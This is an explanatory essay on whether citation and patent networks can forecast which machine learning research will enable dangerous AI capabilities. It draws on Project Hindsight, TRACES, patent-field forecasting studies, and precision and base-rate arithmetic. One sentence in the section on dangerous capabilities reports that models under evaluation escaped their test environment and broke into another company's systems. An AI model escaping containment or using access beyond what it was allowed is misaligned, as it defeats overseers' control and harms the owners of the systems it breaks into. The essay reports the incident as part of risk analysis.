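# Can citation and patent networks show which machine learning advances will unlock dangerous capabilities?

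## What a dependency network records and what a useful warning needs

Scientific papers list the earlier papers they draw on, and patents cite earlier patents. Economists and information scientists turn these records into networks, which they use to measure how much an invention mattered, follow knowledge from one place to another and, sometimes, forecast which fields will grow.

A government or research funder that worries about artificial intelligence (AI) wants to know now which line of machine learning research will make a dangerous capability possible. Most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A good answer would let the funder pay for defences early or hold some work back. But authors, patent applicants and patent examiners made citation and patent records for quite different purposes, so their usefulness here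 depends heavily on what a link in them means.

### Citations, patents and dependencies

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and a link means that one paper cites another. In a patent network, the nodes are patents or classes of patents, and a link means that one cites another. The funder needs a dependency network, in which the nodes can be papers, patents, methods or fields, and a link means that one builds on another.

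Researchers at Google published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. Two early language models, BERT and GPT, build on it, and so does the Vision Transformer, which applies the design to images. The BERT paper cites the Transformer paper, so the citation points back in time. It is more natural to read the dependency forwards, as Transformer → BERT, where the Transformer is upstream and BERT is downstream.

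Published networks differ in the direction of their links. In *LINEAGE*, a network of AI papers, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) draw links from earlier papers to later ones. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) also draws links from inputs to the results that depend on them, but it describes a graph of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, that links each statement to its premises. Either direction works if readers know which one is used, since a node with many incoming links is heavily used in the Mathlib graph but heavily dependent on other nodes under the opposite convention.

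The difference between a citation and a dependency matters much more. A citation records an acknowledgement: the authors of B thought they should mention A. They may have used A's method, but they may also have wanted a dataset, some background or a rival to compare themselves with. A dependency is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened otherwise: B would not have come, or not so soon, without A. One can write it as a difference between two dates:

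D = (date of B in a world without A) − (actual date of B)

If D is zero, A did not affect when B arrived, even if B's paper cites A many times. If D is ten years, or B would never have arrived without A, A is an enabling advance. Slowing A down could delay B by at most roughly D. Citation data include the date B arrived but not the date it would have arrived without A.

Papers often cite work that had little influence on them. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers with papers from 2015 to rate how much 17,154 of their own references had influenced their research choices. The lowest of the five ratings is almost exactly a counterfactual: the "paper would've been very similar without this reference". The second lowest is for small effects, such as an added sentence in the discussion. Together, these two ratings accounted for 54% of the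 references.

Highly cited works were more likely to have had a major influence, meaning that they shaped the core of the citing paper or motivated the whole project. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a referenced work with a single citation and 20.6% for one with 10,000. A forecaster could therefore improve the odds by following links to heavily cited work. But about four in five of those links would still not reflect a major influence, and waiting for a paper to collect 10,000 citations would take too long for an early warning.

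Authors can also misreport which papers influenced them. *Measuring academic influence* (2015), which likewise relies on authors to label their references, points out that they may feel obliged to credit a respected paper that helped them little, or may not notice, or not care to admit, how much another paper helped. Even an author who remembers everything correctly knows only what their own paper depended on, not what the field did. If a second group was six months behind with the same result, the first group advanced the field by only six months.

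Patent citations have a similar problem. In *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) surveyed inventors about the patents theirs cited and about uncited placebo patents. Inventors reported more communication with the cited work than with the placebos, so citations carry some signal, but about half of them did not correspond to any communication the inventors perceived. Inventors still tended to rate patents with more citations as more important.

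Much of this noise averages out when a researcher adds up thousands of citations between whole fields, but it is a serious problem when the question is whether one particular result was necessary for another. Some distortions remain even in the totals. *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2017) groups the pitfalls under four headings: the patent office, the period and technology, the examiner, and strategic behaviour.

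One remedy is to label each link with its purpose. *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the references in about a million AI papers into seven types, based on the text around them. The types range from "extends", which is strong, to "compares" and "background", which are weak, and only the four strongest count as descent. This removes many links that don't show descent, but it can't supply links that are missing from every reference list. Some improvements to a method appear only in release notes or blog posts, and papers tend to mention their inspiration in the text without formally citing it, so the team added both kinds of link by hand.

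A link's label can also suggest a stronger dependency than the evidence supports. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) connects 32,559 papers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision with 573,126 typed links. The largest type, at 35%, is "causal extension", for cases where a result in one paper "causally enables" a development in another. The process starts from sentences that make a causal claim of any sort. The sample sentence for this type, for example, explains why convolution, an older image-processing technique, handles distant parts of a picture badly. The method then extends such claims to pairs of papers with related meaning. Human annotators upheld about 80% of a sample of labels across all six types, which is decent evidence that the labels fit the papers but doesn't show what would have happened if the earlier paper had never appeared.

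Even a perfect record of who used what would not show whether they needed it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of computers, which require switching components but can use relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. A network built from one computer's history would show a link from the vacuum tube, but not that another kind of switch would have worked. To find a bottleneck in AI research, a forecaster would have to know about the alternatives that nobody cited because nobody needed them.

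### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno reserves the term for skills that materially weaken some constraint on a credible path to harm.

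Danger therefore depends partly on the user. Musheno describes a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder of resources leading up to it: money, expertise, materials, equipment and people. A state laboratory already has most of these resources, a novice has few, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. In one study he cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. (The trial tested models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026.) Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal evaluation had escaped their test environment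 and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines capabilities partly by who would use them. One is the ability to advise a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability to raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of top experts. The second could arrive years before or after the first, and could depend on different research. Karnofsky also writes that "No AI risk is only about AI", since tighter control over key materials could remove much of the danger from an unchanged model.

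The question "Which research will lead to AI-assisted bioweapons?" is too vague to score. A forecast needs to specify a capability, a kind of user and a test for when that user has that capability. A network of machine learning papers can help forecast at most the AI part of the path to a bioweapon, because it has no nodes for laboratory skill or for rules on who may buy synthetic DNA.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

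The reason to want such a forecast is to guide "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, and exceedingly difficult to make a ban watertight, but he argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, his approach would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible.

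Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, reworked the idea for governments and research funders. The original working paper calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". It focuses less on which technologies are good or bad and more on how they affect one another. A safety technology modifies a risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant; a defensive technology protects against it; a substitute makes it unnecessary. Later versions are more modest. By December 2023 the "principle" in the original title had become a "consideration", and the peer-reviewed article (2024) was renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation*. In every version, the approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Citation and patent networks are one possible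 way to foresee those effects.

Foreseeing a technology's effects includes judging whether it will be helpful or harmful, which is harder than it looks. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts thought such a shield, though it seems plainly defensive, would make a first strike more tempting for the country behind it. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, arguing that it would help with other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now include it. A network can show that one piece of work leads to another, but judging whether the result is good or bad requires other information.

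### Four tests for a warning

A funder could reasonably ask four things of any method that claims to give early warning:

- Does it name the right upstream work, the enabling advance itself, as opposed to a popular paper nearby?
- Does it do so before the capability arrives? The interval between the warning and the arrival is the lead time. A method that needs three years of citations can't warn about something that takes two.
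- Are there few enough false alarms for anyone to act on the list?
- Can it tell research with dangerous descendants from research with useful ones, given that the same work often has both?

The third test is the easiest to misjudge. Suppose there are 1,000 areas of machine learning research, and 10 of them enable some dangerous capability. The base rate, meaning the share of all areas that are enabling, is 1%. Suppose also that a tool finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5 areas on average.

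| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly enabling | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not enabling | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All areas | 57.5 | 942.5 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the tool flagged, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, which here is 8 out of 57.5, or about 14%. Roughly six of every seven warnings are therefore false, despite the high recall.

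The cause is the low base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 areas were enabling and the tool performed just as well, it would find 80 and wrongly flag 45, for a precision of 64%. With only 10 enabling areas, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for precision to reach 50%. Overall accuracy is useless here because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% of areas correctly, compared with about 95% for this one.

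A precision of 14% could still be useful. It is fourteen times what picking at random would achieve, and a small staff could manage to read up on 58 areas. Restricting 58 areas to catch 8 would be much harder to justify.

Real figures can be lower than these, even when the papers to be found already exist. Wu and colleagues asked 19 search systems to find the papers connected to a given paper in the LINEAGE network, where a link means that the later paper used the earlier one's method as a baseline in its experiments. The strongest AI-agent system, which returned 20 papers per query, reached a recall of 32% and a precision of 10%. Each query had only about 8 correct papers, so even a perfect system would have reached only about 40% precision. Average recall across systems fell from 28% for papers one link away to 7% for papers three links away. An enabling advance may well be several links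 upstream of the capability, and a forecaster has to identify it before the later links have formed.

Researchers usually test a forecasting method with a backtest, which avoids waiting years for results by running the method on past events using only the data available before them. Muntakim and colleagues trained their model on papers up to 2020, tuned it on 2021 and 2022, and tested it on links made by papers from 2023 and 2024. When they shuffled the publication years, the model's score fell by 0.288 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the model had used the order in which work appeared. However, it predicted typed links between papers, not what an AI system will be able to do.

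A backtest can easily be invalidated by information from after the forecast date. Today's citation counts for a 2017 paper include later citations, and today's division of the field into areas also reflects later developments. Nobody in 2016 had a category for large language models. A backtest also needs a list of the areas that were truly enabling. The example of the 1,000 areas assumes that somebody has identified those 10, but if they were identified from the citations themselves, the test is circular.

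## Project Hindsight and TRACES: tracing finished technologies back to their research

In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to work out by hand which research had made particular technologies possible. The Defense Department studied weapons in Project Hindsight. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic science, responded with TRACES, a study of civilian inventions. The two agencies reached nearly opposite conclusions about the value of science done without a practical goal, mostly because they counted different things.

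### How Hindsight traced a weapon

Project Hindsight was meant to show managers in the armed services what their weapons had gained from the about $10 billion spent on scientific and technical investigations between 1945 and 1963. The project's final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), covers 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Where possible, the project chose systems with a predecessor that did roughly the same job. Anything the new system used that the old one lacked was a candidate for tracing.

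Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers began with the design documents and the design engineers. They asked each engineer where an idea had come from, interviewed the person named, and repeated the question until they reached the originator. They recorded "Events", each a novel idea and the work that first examined or tested it. They had about three months per system, which was rarely enough. They covered an estimated 20% of the Events behind the C-141A transport aircraft but over 95% of those behind the mines. In total they found 710 Events, perhaps a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found.

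The gaps may not have distorted the proportions much. When two teams studied the same torpedo separately, the larger sample included about 90% of the Events in the smaller one, and the mix of funders and costs was essentially the same. But both teams followed the same rules, so their agreement isn't evidence that the rules were good.

Teams traced a technology back only to about 1945. If the predecessor already used a cruder form of it, they stopped at the predecessor's development, which was generally after 1945. The limit for science was looser and allowed some Events from as early as 1935.

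Another rule divided the Events into science and technology. Theory and experiments on natural phenomena counted as science. New materials, new devices, manufacturing methods, and measurements needed for a design counted as technology. Science was "undirected" if it started from an observed phenomenon and ended in a report to other scientists, and "directed" if it started from somebody's problem and ended in a report to that person.

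By these rules, 91% of the Events were technology and 9% were science. Undirected science made up 0.3%, or about two Events out of 710.

### The dispute over the wording

A draft of Hindsight's first report called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that the National Science Foundation and the White House's Office of Science and Technology, which funded basic research, had expressed concern about the draft, and that the Defense Department then rewrote the passage. The published version said instead that recent science had contributed most "when the effort was oriented".

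The two sentences describe the same data, but the first reads like a reason to cut a budget and the second like advice on managing one. Both are about "recent" science, which the study defined by its cut-off date. The 1969 report is much more careful. It warns that the study supports no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important events fell outside its period. It also says that people who knew no wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor. Funders need counterfactual claims of this kind, but this one is based on the report's judgement, not on the 710 Events.

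### How TRACES got the opposite answer

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968) traced five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnetic materials), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid). It sorted events into "nonmission" research (done for knowledge without special regard for its use), "mission-oriented" research, and development. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, a category close to Hindsight's "undirected" research, and all five innovations originated in nonmission research.

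| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on earlier ones | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest work counted | About 1945, or 1935 for some science | No 20-year limit; 30% of nonmission events came at least 30 years before the innovation |
| Latest work counted | Development of the weapon | Introduction of the innovation |
| Who classified the events | Teams using one common scheme | Each team, independently |
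| Undirected share | 0.3% | About 70% |

The time window is the best-known explanation for the gap. Hindsight found that directed science took about nine years to reach a system, while some undirected science took 20 or more. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, only nine years after the 1945 cut-off, so the study was unlikely to count slower contributions.

The timings in TRACES allow a rough check on how much the window explains. By 20 years before an innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 of 100 events were nonmission, discarding everything older than 20 years would leave 21 of them. If the other 30 events all followed the mission-oriented timing, about 19 of those would remain, and the nonmission share would fall from 70% to 53%. With a ten-year window it would still be about 48%. The window therefore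 lowers the nonmission share, but on these cases it doesn't bring it anywhere near 0.3%.

Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of cases. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with an older weapon of the same type, so it left out the science they shared. Studying a mature technology through its latest upgrade in this way tends to make it look like the product of engineering. TRACES chose technologies that were new when they appeared and stopped counting at their introduction, which left out the years of engineering that followed and would tend to make them look like the product of science.

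Differences in classification also widened the gap. Hindsight always classified a new material as technology, while a TRACES team could classify the same work as nonmission research if nobody had an application in mind.

A made-up history shows how these choices can combine to give different results without either team making a factual error. A physicist explains the magnetism of certain oxides in 1930, a company makes a better oxide in 1948 to meet a known need, and an engineer builds it into a radar in 1958. A Hindsight team tracing the radar would discard the physics as too old and record two technology Events, so undirected science would account for 0% of the total. A TRACES team tracing the oxide would stop in 1948 and record one nonmission event and one other, so undirected science would account for 50%.

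Each agency's rules also favoured the kind of research it paid for. This may not have been deliberate, since a weapons department would ask what improved its weapons. *Looking both ways*, a 2018 review of ways to assess how research affects policy, argues more generally that the choices built into an assessment alter what it examines. A statement such as "70% of the enabling work was basic research" is therefore meaningless to a forecaster without the start date, the end date and the list of cases.

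### What the Army's later studies added

Between 2004 and 2006, three researchers at the National Defense University repeated the exercise for the Army under the name Hindsight Revisited. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarises the results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. The researchers found 134 "critical technology events", most of them late in the path from basic research to engineering.

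Project Hindsight warns readers not to conclude that basic research is unimportant, because it counted only improvements over a technology's predecessor. It says it could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to early quantum theory and found critical events all along the way, but decided that this would not help explain what had been critical in the Defense Department's own development work.

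The later studies disagreed with the original about how science contributes to weapons. The 1969 report held that science had mainly been used to explain phenomena to engineers. Lyons and colleagues concluded that basic research directly supplies the foundations of a system, usually well before the weapons programme starts. Their conclusion is plausible, and they illustrate it with the research behind a tank round. But their method left out most research done that early, so we can't tell from the 134 events how often basic research plays this role.

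They also counted more kinds of events, including management decisions, such as choosing a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the Abrams, and some technical advances that never went into the weapon. A management decision may not produce a paper or patent, so a network built from publications could miss it even if every citation were accurate.

### Many small advances or one decisive one

Hindsight's result on how innovations combine is a bigger problem for forecasters than the argument about basic science. Better performance or lower cost came largely from many innovations acting together, which Sherwin and Isenson called their most significant finding in *Project Hindsight*, their 1967 article in *Science*. For most of the systems, the teams found 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945. Almost no single Event, or small group of Events, accounted for much of a new capability.

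Project Hindsight gave every Event in a weapon equal weight because one advance could depend on others to be useful. The final report gives the example of the transistor, which would have done little for a missile's guidance computer if the other parts had still been large, leaky capacitors, huge iron cores and lead storage batteries.

That step is doubtful. The example suggests that the computer needed all of its parts, so removing any one of them might have delayed it. Elsewhere the report describes each Event as contributing a negligible improvement, which implies that removing one would hardly matter. Someone who wants to slow a technology down would need to know which is true, but the teams did not measure the delay that removing an Event would have caused. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, also objected to weighting the Events equally, since the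 transistor was one of the few credited to basic science.

The report limits its finding to cases where the old and new systems were technologically similar. It predicts that a study of the first atomic bomb would instead find a small number of very significant Events, involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists. The howitzer is a different kind of exception, because five to seven Events, including better steel and a way of welding aluminium, were enough to improve it markedly. Going from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50.

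The report identifies four lines of work that also served many weapons: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors with their associated miniature components. Searching for widely shared building blocks may therefore work better than searching for one decisive result, though blocking one would also block its useful applications. It is unclear whether a dangerous AI capability would be more like an improved missile or the first bomb. If it is more like the missile, a list with one paper at the top would be misleading however good the network was.

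### What people could see at the time

Sherwin and Isenson also found that only 10% of the innovations in a new weapon existed when engineers designed its predecessor, 10 to 20 years earlier. A literature search at that time would therefore have missed about 90% of the next weapon's ingredients. The tracing rules exaggerate that share because they left out much of the older work, but the problem affects any forecast made that far ahead.

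Forecasts made much later also went wrong. Development of the Bullpup missile, the C-141 aircraft and the Lance missile began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the Events showed that it wasn't. About 41% of Lance's Events came after development had started. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering blames engineers' habit of judging an advanced design by extrapolating from earlier ones, sometimes too far. These engineers were specialists forecasting the needs of their own project, and they had far more information than an outside funder would have.

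Researchers who produced the more basic knowledge seldom knew of its many eventual uses, so the project worked backwards from weapons. In several important scientific cases, colleagues knew about the work but disagreed sharply over its merit, and the researcher had to leave the group and find money elsewhere. In at least four of the project's examples, ideas that met this kind of resistance became dominant technologies. A panel of experts asked to name the enabling advances might well have omitted them.

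### The missing failures

All of these studies began with technologies that worked and traced what kind of research lay behind them. This is a serious problem for forecasting, which requires estimating how likely a given piece of research is to produce a working technology.

The second question can't be answered from the 710 Events, because the teams recorded only research that somebody had used. Those Events could be half of 1,420 comparable pieces of research from the same period or 1% of 71,000, and Hindsight's published percentages would be the same. Tracing backwards can therefore help estimate a warning sign's recall but not its precision, which also depends on how often the sign appeared and nothing followed. TRACES has the same limitation, because it found undirected research behind all five of its innovations but didn't count the undirected research that led to no innovation.

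By a rough estimate, the 710 Events that Hindsight traced cost about $33 million in total, or 0.3% of the $10 billion. This assumes that each Event cost the median for its type, which was about $45,000 for a Defense-funded technology Event and $60,000 for a science one. The true total was probably a good deal higher, since a few expensive projects can pull the average well above the median. Much of the rest of the $10 billion went into weapons that nobody traced, but the teams had no way to tell that spending apart from spending on research that came to nothing.

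The final report acknowledges that the project had no control group and did not investigate unused research. It defends this by arguing that failure is extremely hard to define, and the Navaho missile is a good example. Navaho never became operational, so a researcher might have counted it as a failure, yet it was one of the most productive programmes in the study. Work on guidance systems, airborne computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines for later weapons was traced back to it.

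The remedy is to work forwards as well, by taking all the research from a given year, used or not, and following it for a fixed period. Doing this by hand would have been a huge job, since Hindsight needed over 100 people and four years to trace 20 systems. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks*, a 2020 paper, calls the labour involved a significant disadvantage of historical tracing, which also depends on experts to pick out the important events. Citation records make tracing in both directions much less laborious, and methods such as main path analysis can pick out chains of descent automatically. The records also include papers and patents that nobody went on to use, so a forecaster can count the failures, provided the study doesn't begin with a list of successes.

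## Citations between patent fields as a forecast of where patenting will grow

Economists have since built networks from whole patent records. To cover so many patents, they usually give up detail by making each node a field, such as organic compounds or semiconductor devices. A link measures how often patents in one field cite patents in another. The forecasts assume that if the fields a technology draws on are growing quickly, the technology should grow soon afterwards.

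### A matrix of which fields cite which

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested this idea on 1.8 million US patents that inventors applied for between 1975 and 2004. They sorted the patents into 36 subcategories and, at a finer level, into several hundred classes. They then built a matrix with a row for each citing field and a column for each cited one. Each entry is a share:

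share of field j's outside citations that go to field k = (citations from j to k) ÷ (citations from j to all fields other than j)

Most patent citations go to other patents in the same field, but the main version of the test leaves these out. A field can keep growing for reasons unrelated to its earlier inventions, such as a steady rise in government funding. Its own past growth is therefore weak evidence that new inventions build on earlier ones, and growth in other fields is better evidence.

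The matrix changes slowly. Its entries in one decade have a correlation above 0.9 with those in the next, and above 0.8 with those two decades later. This allowed the three economists to use the 1975–1994 citation pattern for later years.

For the predictions they used a version that also keeps track of time. They calculated how often patents in field j cited patents in field k one year after the cited invention, two years after, and so on up to ten. Expected patenting in field j is then:

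expected patents in j in year t = the sum, over every other field k and every age a from 1 to 10, of (j's citation rate to k at age a) × (patents in k in year t − a)

Suppose that before 1995 every 100 patents in field k received four citations from field j seven years later. If field k produced 1,000 patents in 1990, they would add 40 to the expected figure for field j in 1997.

The paper illustrates the idea with chemical coatings and with nuclear and X-ray technology, two fields that had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray patents drew about a quarter of their outside citations from electrical measuring and testing. Coatings patents drew a similar share from miscellaneous chemicals, which grew much faster than electrical measuring over the following decade. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

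### What the 55% measures

The main regression has 360 observations, one for each of the 36 subcategories in each year from 1995 to 2004. Fields with 10% more expected patenting had about 8% more actual patenting, and expected patenting accounted for about 55% of the variation in actual levels.

The 55% figure is an R², which measures how closely the observations lie to a fitted line, and the line was fitted to the same ten years. It is not the share of forecasts that were right or the share of growth that the network predicted. It also describes levels of patenting, so it is high partly because fields with many patents go on having many. Expected patenting reflects some of this persistence, because a field that produced many patents before 1995 also made many citations. Its citation rates are therefore high, and so is its expected patenting, even if no upstream field grows.

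Acemoglu and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second regression that removes each field's average size and each year's overall patenting. Fields still patented more than usual when their upstream fields had recently produced many patents, and 10% more expected patenting went with about 8.5% more actual patenting. But the R² fell to 14%, which is the more relevant figure for someone who already knows which fields are large and wants to know where patenting will speed up.

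High demand for a product could instead explain the upstream effect, by raising patenting in related fields at once without any of them building on the others. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists report that upstream patenting predicted later downstream patenting but not the reverse, which counts against this explanation. The results held when the economists dropped any single subcategory, but depended on keeping at least some computer and communication fields. The test years included the internet boom, so the pattern may depend on that boom and may not recur in a later one, such as in AI.

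The lead time is shorter than the phrase "predicting patenting after 1995" suggests. The citation pattern stops at 1994, but the upstream patent counts continue to the year before the one predicted, so the prediction for 2004 uses patents applied for as late as 2003. Nobody could have made that prediction in 2003, because the study counts granted patents by application date and allows five years for the patent office to decide. A forecaster could use only older upstream patents, but the 55% and 14% figures don't apply to that version.

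### Forecasting growth instead of size

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, objected that patenting levels are persistent and so "automatically very predictable". Assuming that every field will produce as many patents next year as this year would forecast well without a network. The objection applies fully to the 55%. It applies much less to the second regression, which removes each field's usual level, but that regression still measures fit, not forecast accuracy.

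Pichler and his co-authors therefore studied growth rates, using 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields. They built a new citation network for each year from 1947 and first checked whether fields grow at similar rates to the fields they cite. The correlation was clearly positive, and stronger over ten years than over one. In 1,000 random rewirings of each field's links, the correlation was around zero.

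They explain the pattern with a model in which each field has a stock of knowledge, K, and a research effort, R. New knowledge in field i depends on its research effort and on the stocks of all the fields it draws on:

new knowledge in i = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × …

Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, where j can be i itself, and θᵢ is a constant for field i's productivity. The exponents α and β are elasticities. A 1% rise in research effort raises new knowledge by α%, and a 1% rise in every stock raises it by β%.

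Now suppose that research effort in field i grows at a constant rate λᵢ. In the long run a stock can grow at a steady rate only if the flow of new knowledge into it grows at that same rate. This gives an equation for the growth rate g of each field:

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β(Wᵢ₁g₁ + Wᵢ₂g₂ + …)

A field's growth is therefore the sum of two parts, one from its own research effort and one from the growth of all the fields it cites.

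Pichler and colleagues give an example with two technologies, where both elasticities are 0.5 and every weight is 0.5. Research effort grows at 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. The equations become:

g₁ = 1% + 0.25(g₁ + g₂)

g₂ = 2.5% + 0.25(g₁ + g₂)

Adding the two equations gives g₁ + g₂ = 3.5% + 0.5(g₁ + g₂), so the two growth rates sum to 7%. A quarter of 7% is 1.75%, which makes g₁ 2.75% and g₂ 4.25%. If the first technology's effort grows at 4% instead of 2%, the sum rises to 9%, and the same steps give 4.25% for g₁ and 4.75% for g₂.

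| | Growth of technology 1 | Growth of technology 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grows at 2% and 5%, no links | 2% | 5% |
| Effort grows at 2% and 5%, with links | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Effort grows at 4% and 5%, no links | 4% | 5% |
| Effort grows at 4% and 5%, with links | 4.25% | 4.75% |

With links between the two technologies, the extra two points of effort growth add 1.5 points to the first technology's growth and half a point to the second's. By the same arithmetic, if a government froze research effort on the first technology at its present level, the second's growth would slow only from 4.25% to 3.75%.

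These values are made up, and the links look much stronger in real data, where estimates of β range from 0.85 for growth over one year to 0.94 for growth over ten. But the model's form limits its use for studying bottlenecks. Because it multiplies the fields' stocks of knowledge together, more knowledge in one field can always make up for less in another, and everything grows smoothly, so the equations can't represent an enabling advance.

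### How much the network improved the forecasts

Pichler and his co-authors then backtested the network model by fitting it to data up to 2002 and predicting patenting in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. Their benchmark was a set of standard time-series models that extrapolate each field from its own history. The gain for a field in a given year is the benchmark's percentage error minus the network model's.

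They did this in two ways. In the "conditional" version, they gave the model the actual future growth of each field's neighbours. In the "unconditional" version, they gave it only data up to 2002, and it predicted each field's growth from that field's own underlying rate, the rates of the fields it cited, and so on for up to three citation links.

| | Neighbours' future growth known | Neighbours' future growth unknown |
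|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28% | 20% |
| Fields with a positive average gain | 86% | 63% |
| Fields with a significant gain | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a significant loss | 6% | 18% |

Only the second column is a forecast. The first shows that patenting in linked fields rises and falls together, but it relies on neighbouring fields' 2009 patent counts, which nobody had in 2002. Some of the 28% may not come from knowledge passing between fields. If the patent office sped up its work one year, grants would rise almost everywhere, and the neighbours' figures would reflect that.

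The network model forecast better than extrapolation on average in all 15 years. But the 20% improvement is a difference between two percentage errors, so a typical error could have fallen from 30% to 10% or from 120% to 100%. In more than a third of fields the network gave no average gain, and in nearly a fifth it made the forecasts significantly worse. A percentage error has no upper limit when a forecast is too high, so a few fields where extrapolation badly overshot could account for much of the average gain.

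The backtest uses some information that would not have been available at the time, because Pichler and colleagues divided patents into fields using the latest classification. They acknowledge a related problem: by keeping the set of fields fixed, they "ignored the emergence of breakthrough technologies", which are the technologies a forecaster worried about dangerous capabilities would care about.

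### Spotting a new class six years early

In *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation*, Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012) tried to get around a fixed list of fields by looking for groups of patents that don't yet have a category. They gave each patent a list of 36 numbers showing how its incoming citations were divided among the 36 subcategories, with citations from its own subcategory set to zero. They then grouped patents with similar lists, on the theory that patents cited by the same mix of outside fields play similar technological roles.

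One test of the method used a subcategory covering agriculture, food and textiles. In 1997 the US patent office created a new class for fabrics, number 442, and moved older patents into it. Using only citations up to 1 January 1991, six years before the class existed, the method divided the subcategory into seven clusters. One closely matched the future class, with a correlation of 0.91 between membership of the two.

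This long lead time is measured against an administrative decision. By 1991 the subcategory already held 2,815 patents that would later move to class 442, about 15% of its total. Fabrics were not a new technology, and a textile engineer could have identified the group without a computer. The result shows that citations can reveal a coherent field that the official categories have missed, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reveal a technology before specialists know about it.

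Érdi and colleagues did not count how many clusters looked like new fields but never became one, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The other six clusters weren't necessarily mistakes, since some could correspond to classes that already existed. But the team chose this subcategory partly because they knew it had gained a new class, and they didn't report results for the other 35 subcategories. We can therefore infer very little about the method's precision from this one success. They describe their clusters as candidates for experts to assess, partly because the method can't determine how many clusters there should be.

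The method also misses any patent that no outside field has cited. In 1991 only 7,671 of the 18,833 patents in the subcategory had a usable citation record, so the method missed about 59% of them. A patent is most likely to be cited about 15 months after it is granted, so the newest work is the most likely to be missing.

### What distorts patent citations

These forecasts all assume that citations show where knowledge came from, but often they don't, because someone other than the inventor chose them. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) examined all US patents granted from 2001 to 2003, the first years in which the patent office recorded who had added each citation. Examiners had added 63% of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40% of patents. Their share was higher in electronics, communications and computer-related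 fields, the fields closest to AI.

US patent applicants must disclose earlier work they know to be relevant, and a court can hold a failure to do so against the patent. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse point out that European law has no such duty, so European patents contain fewer citations, mostly from examiners. A network built from European records could therefore look different even if the inventions were the same. Outside lawyers also distort citations, because they tend to cite documents their firm already knows.

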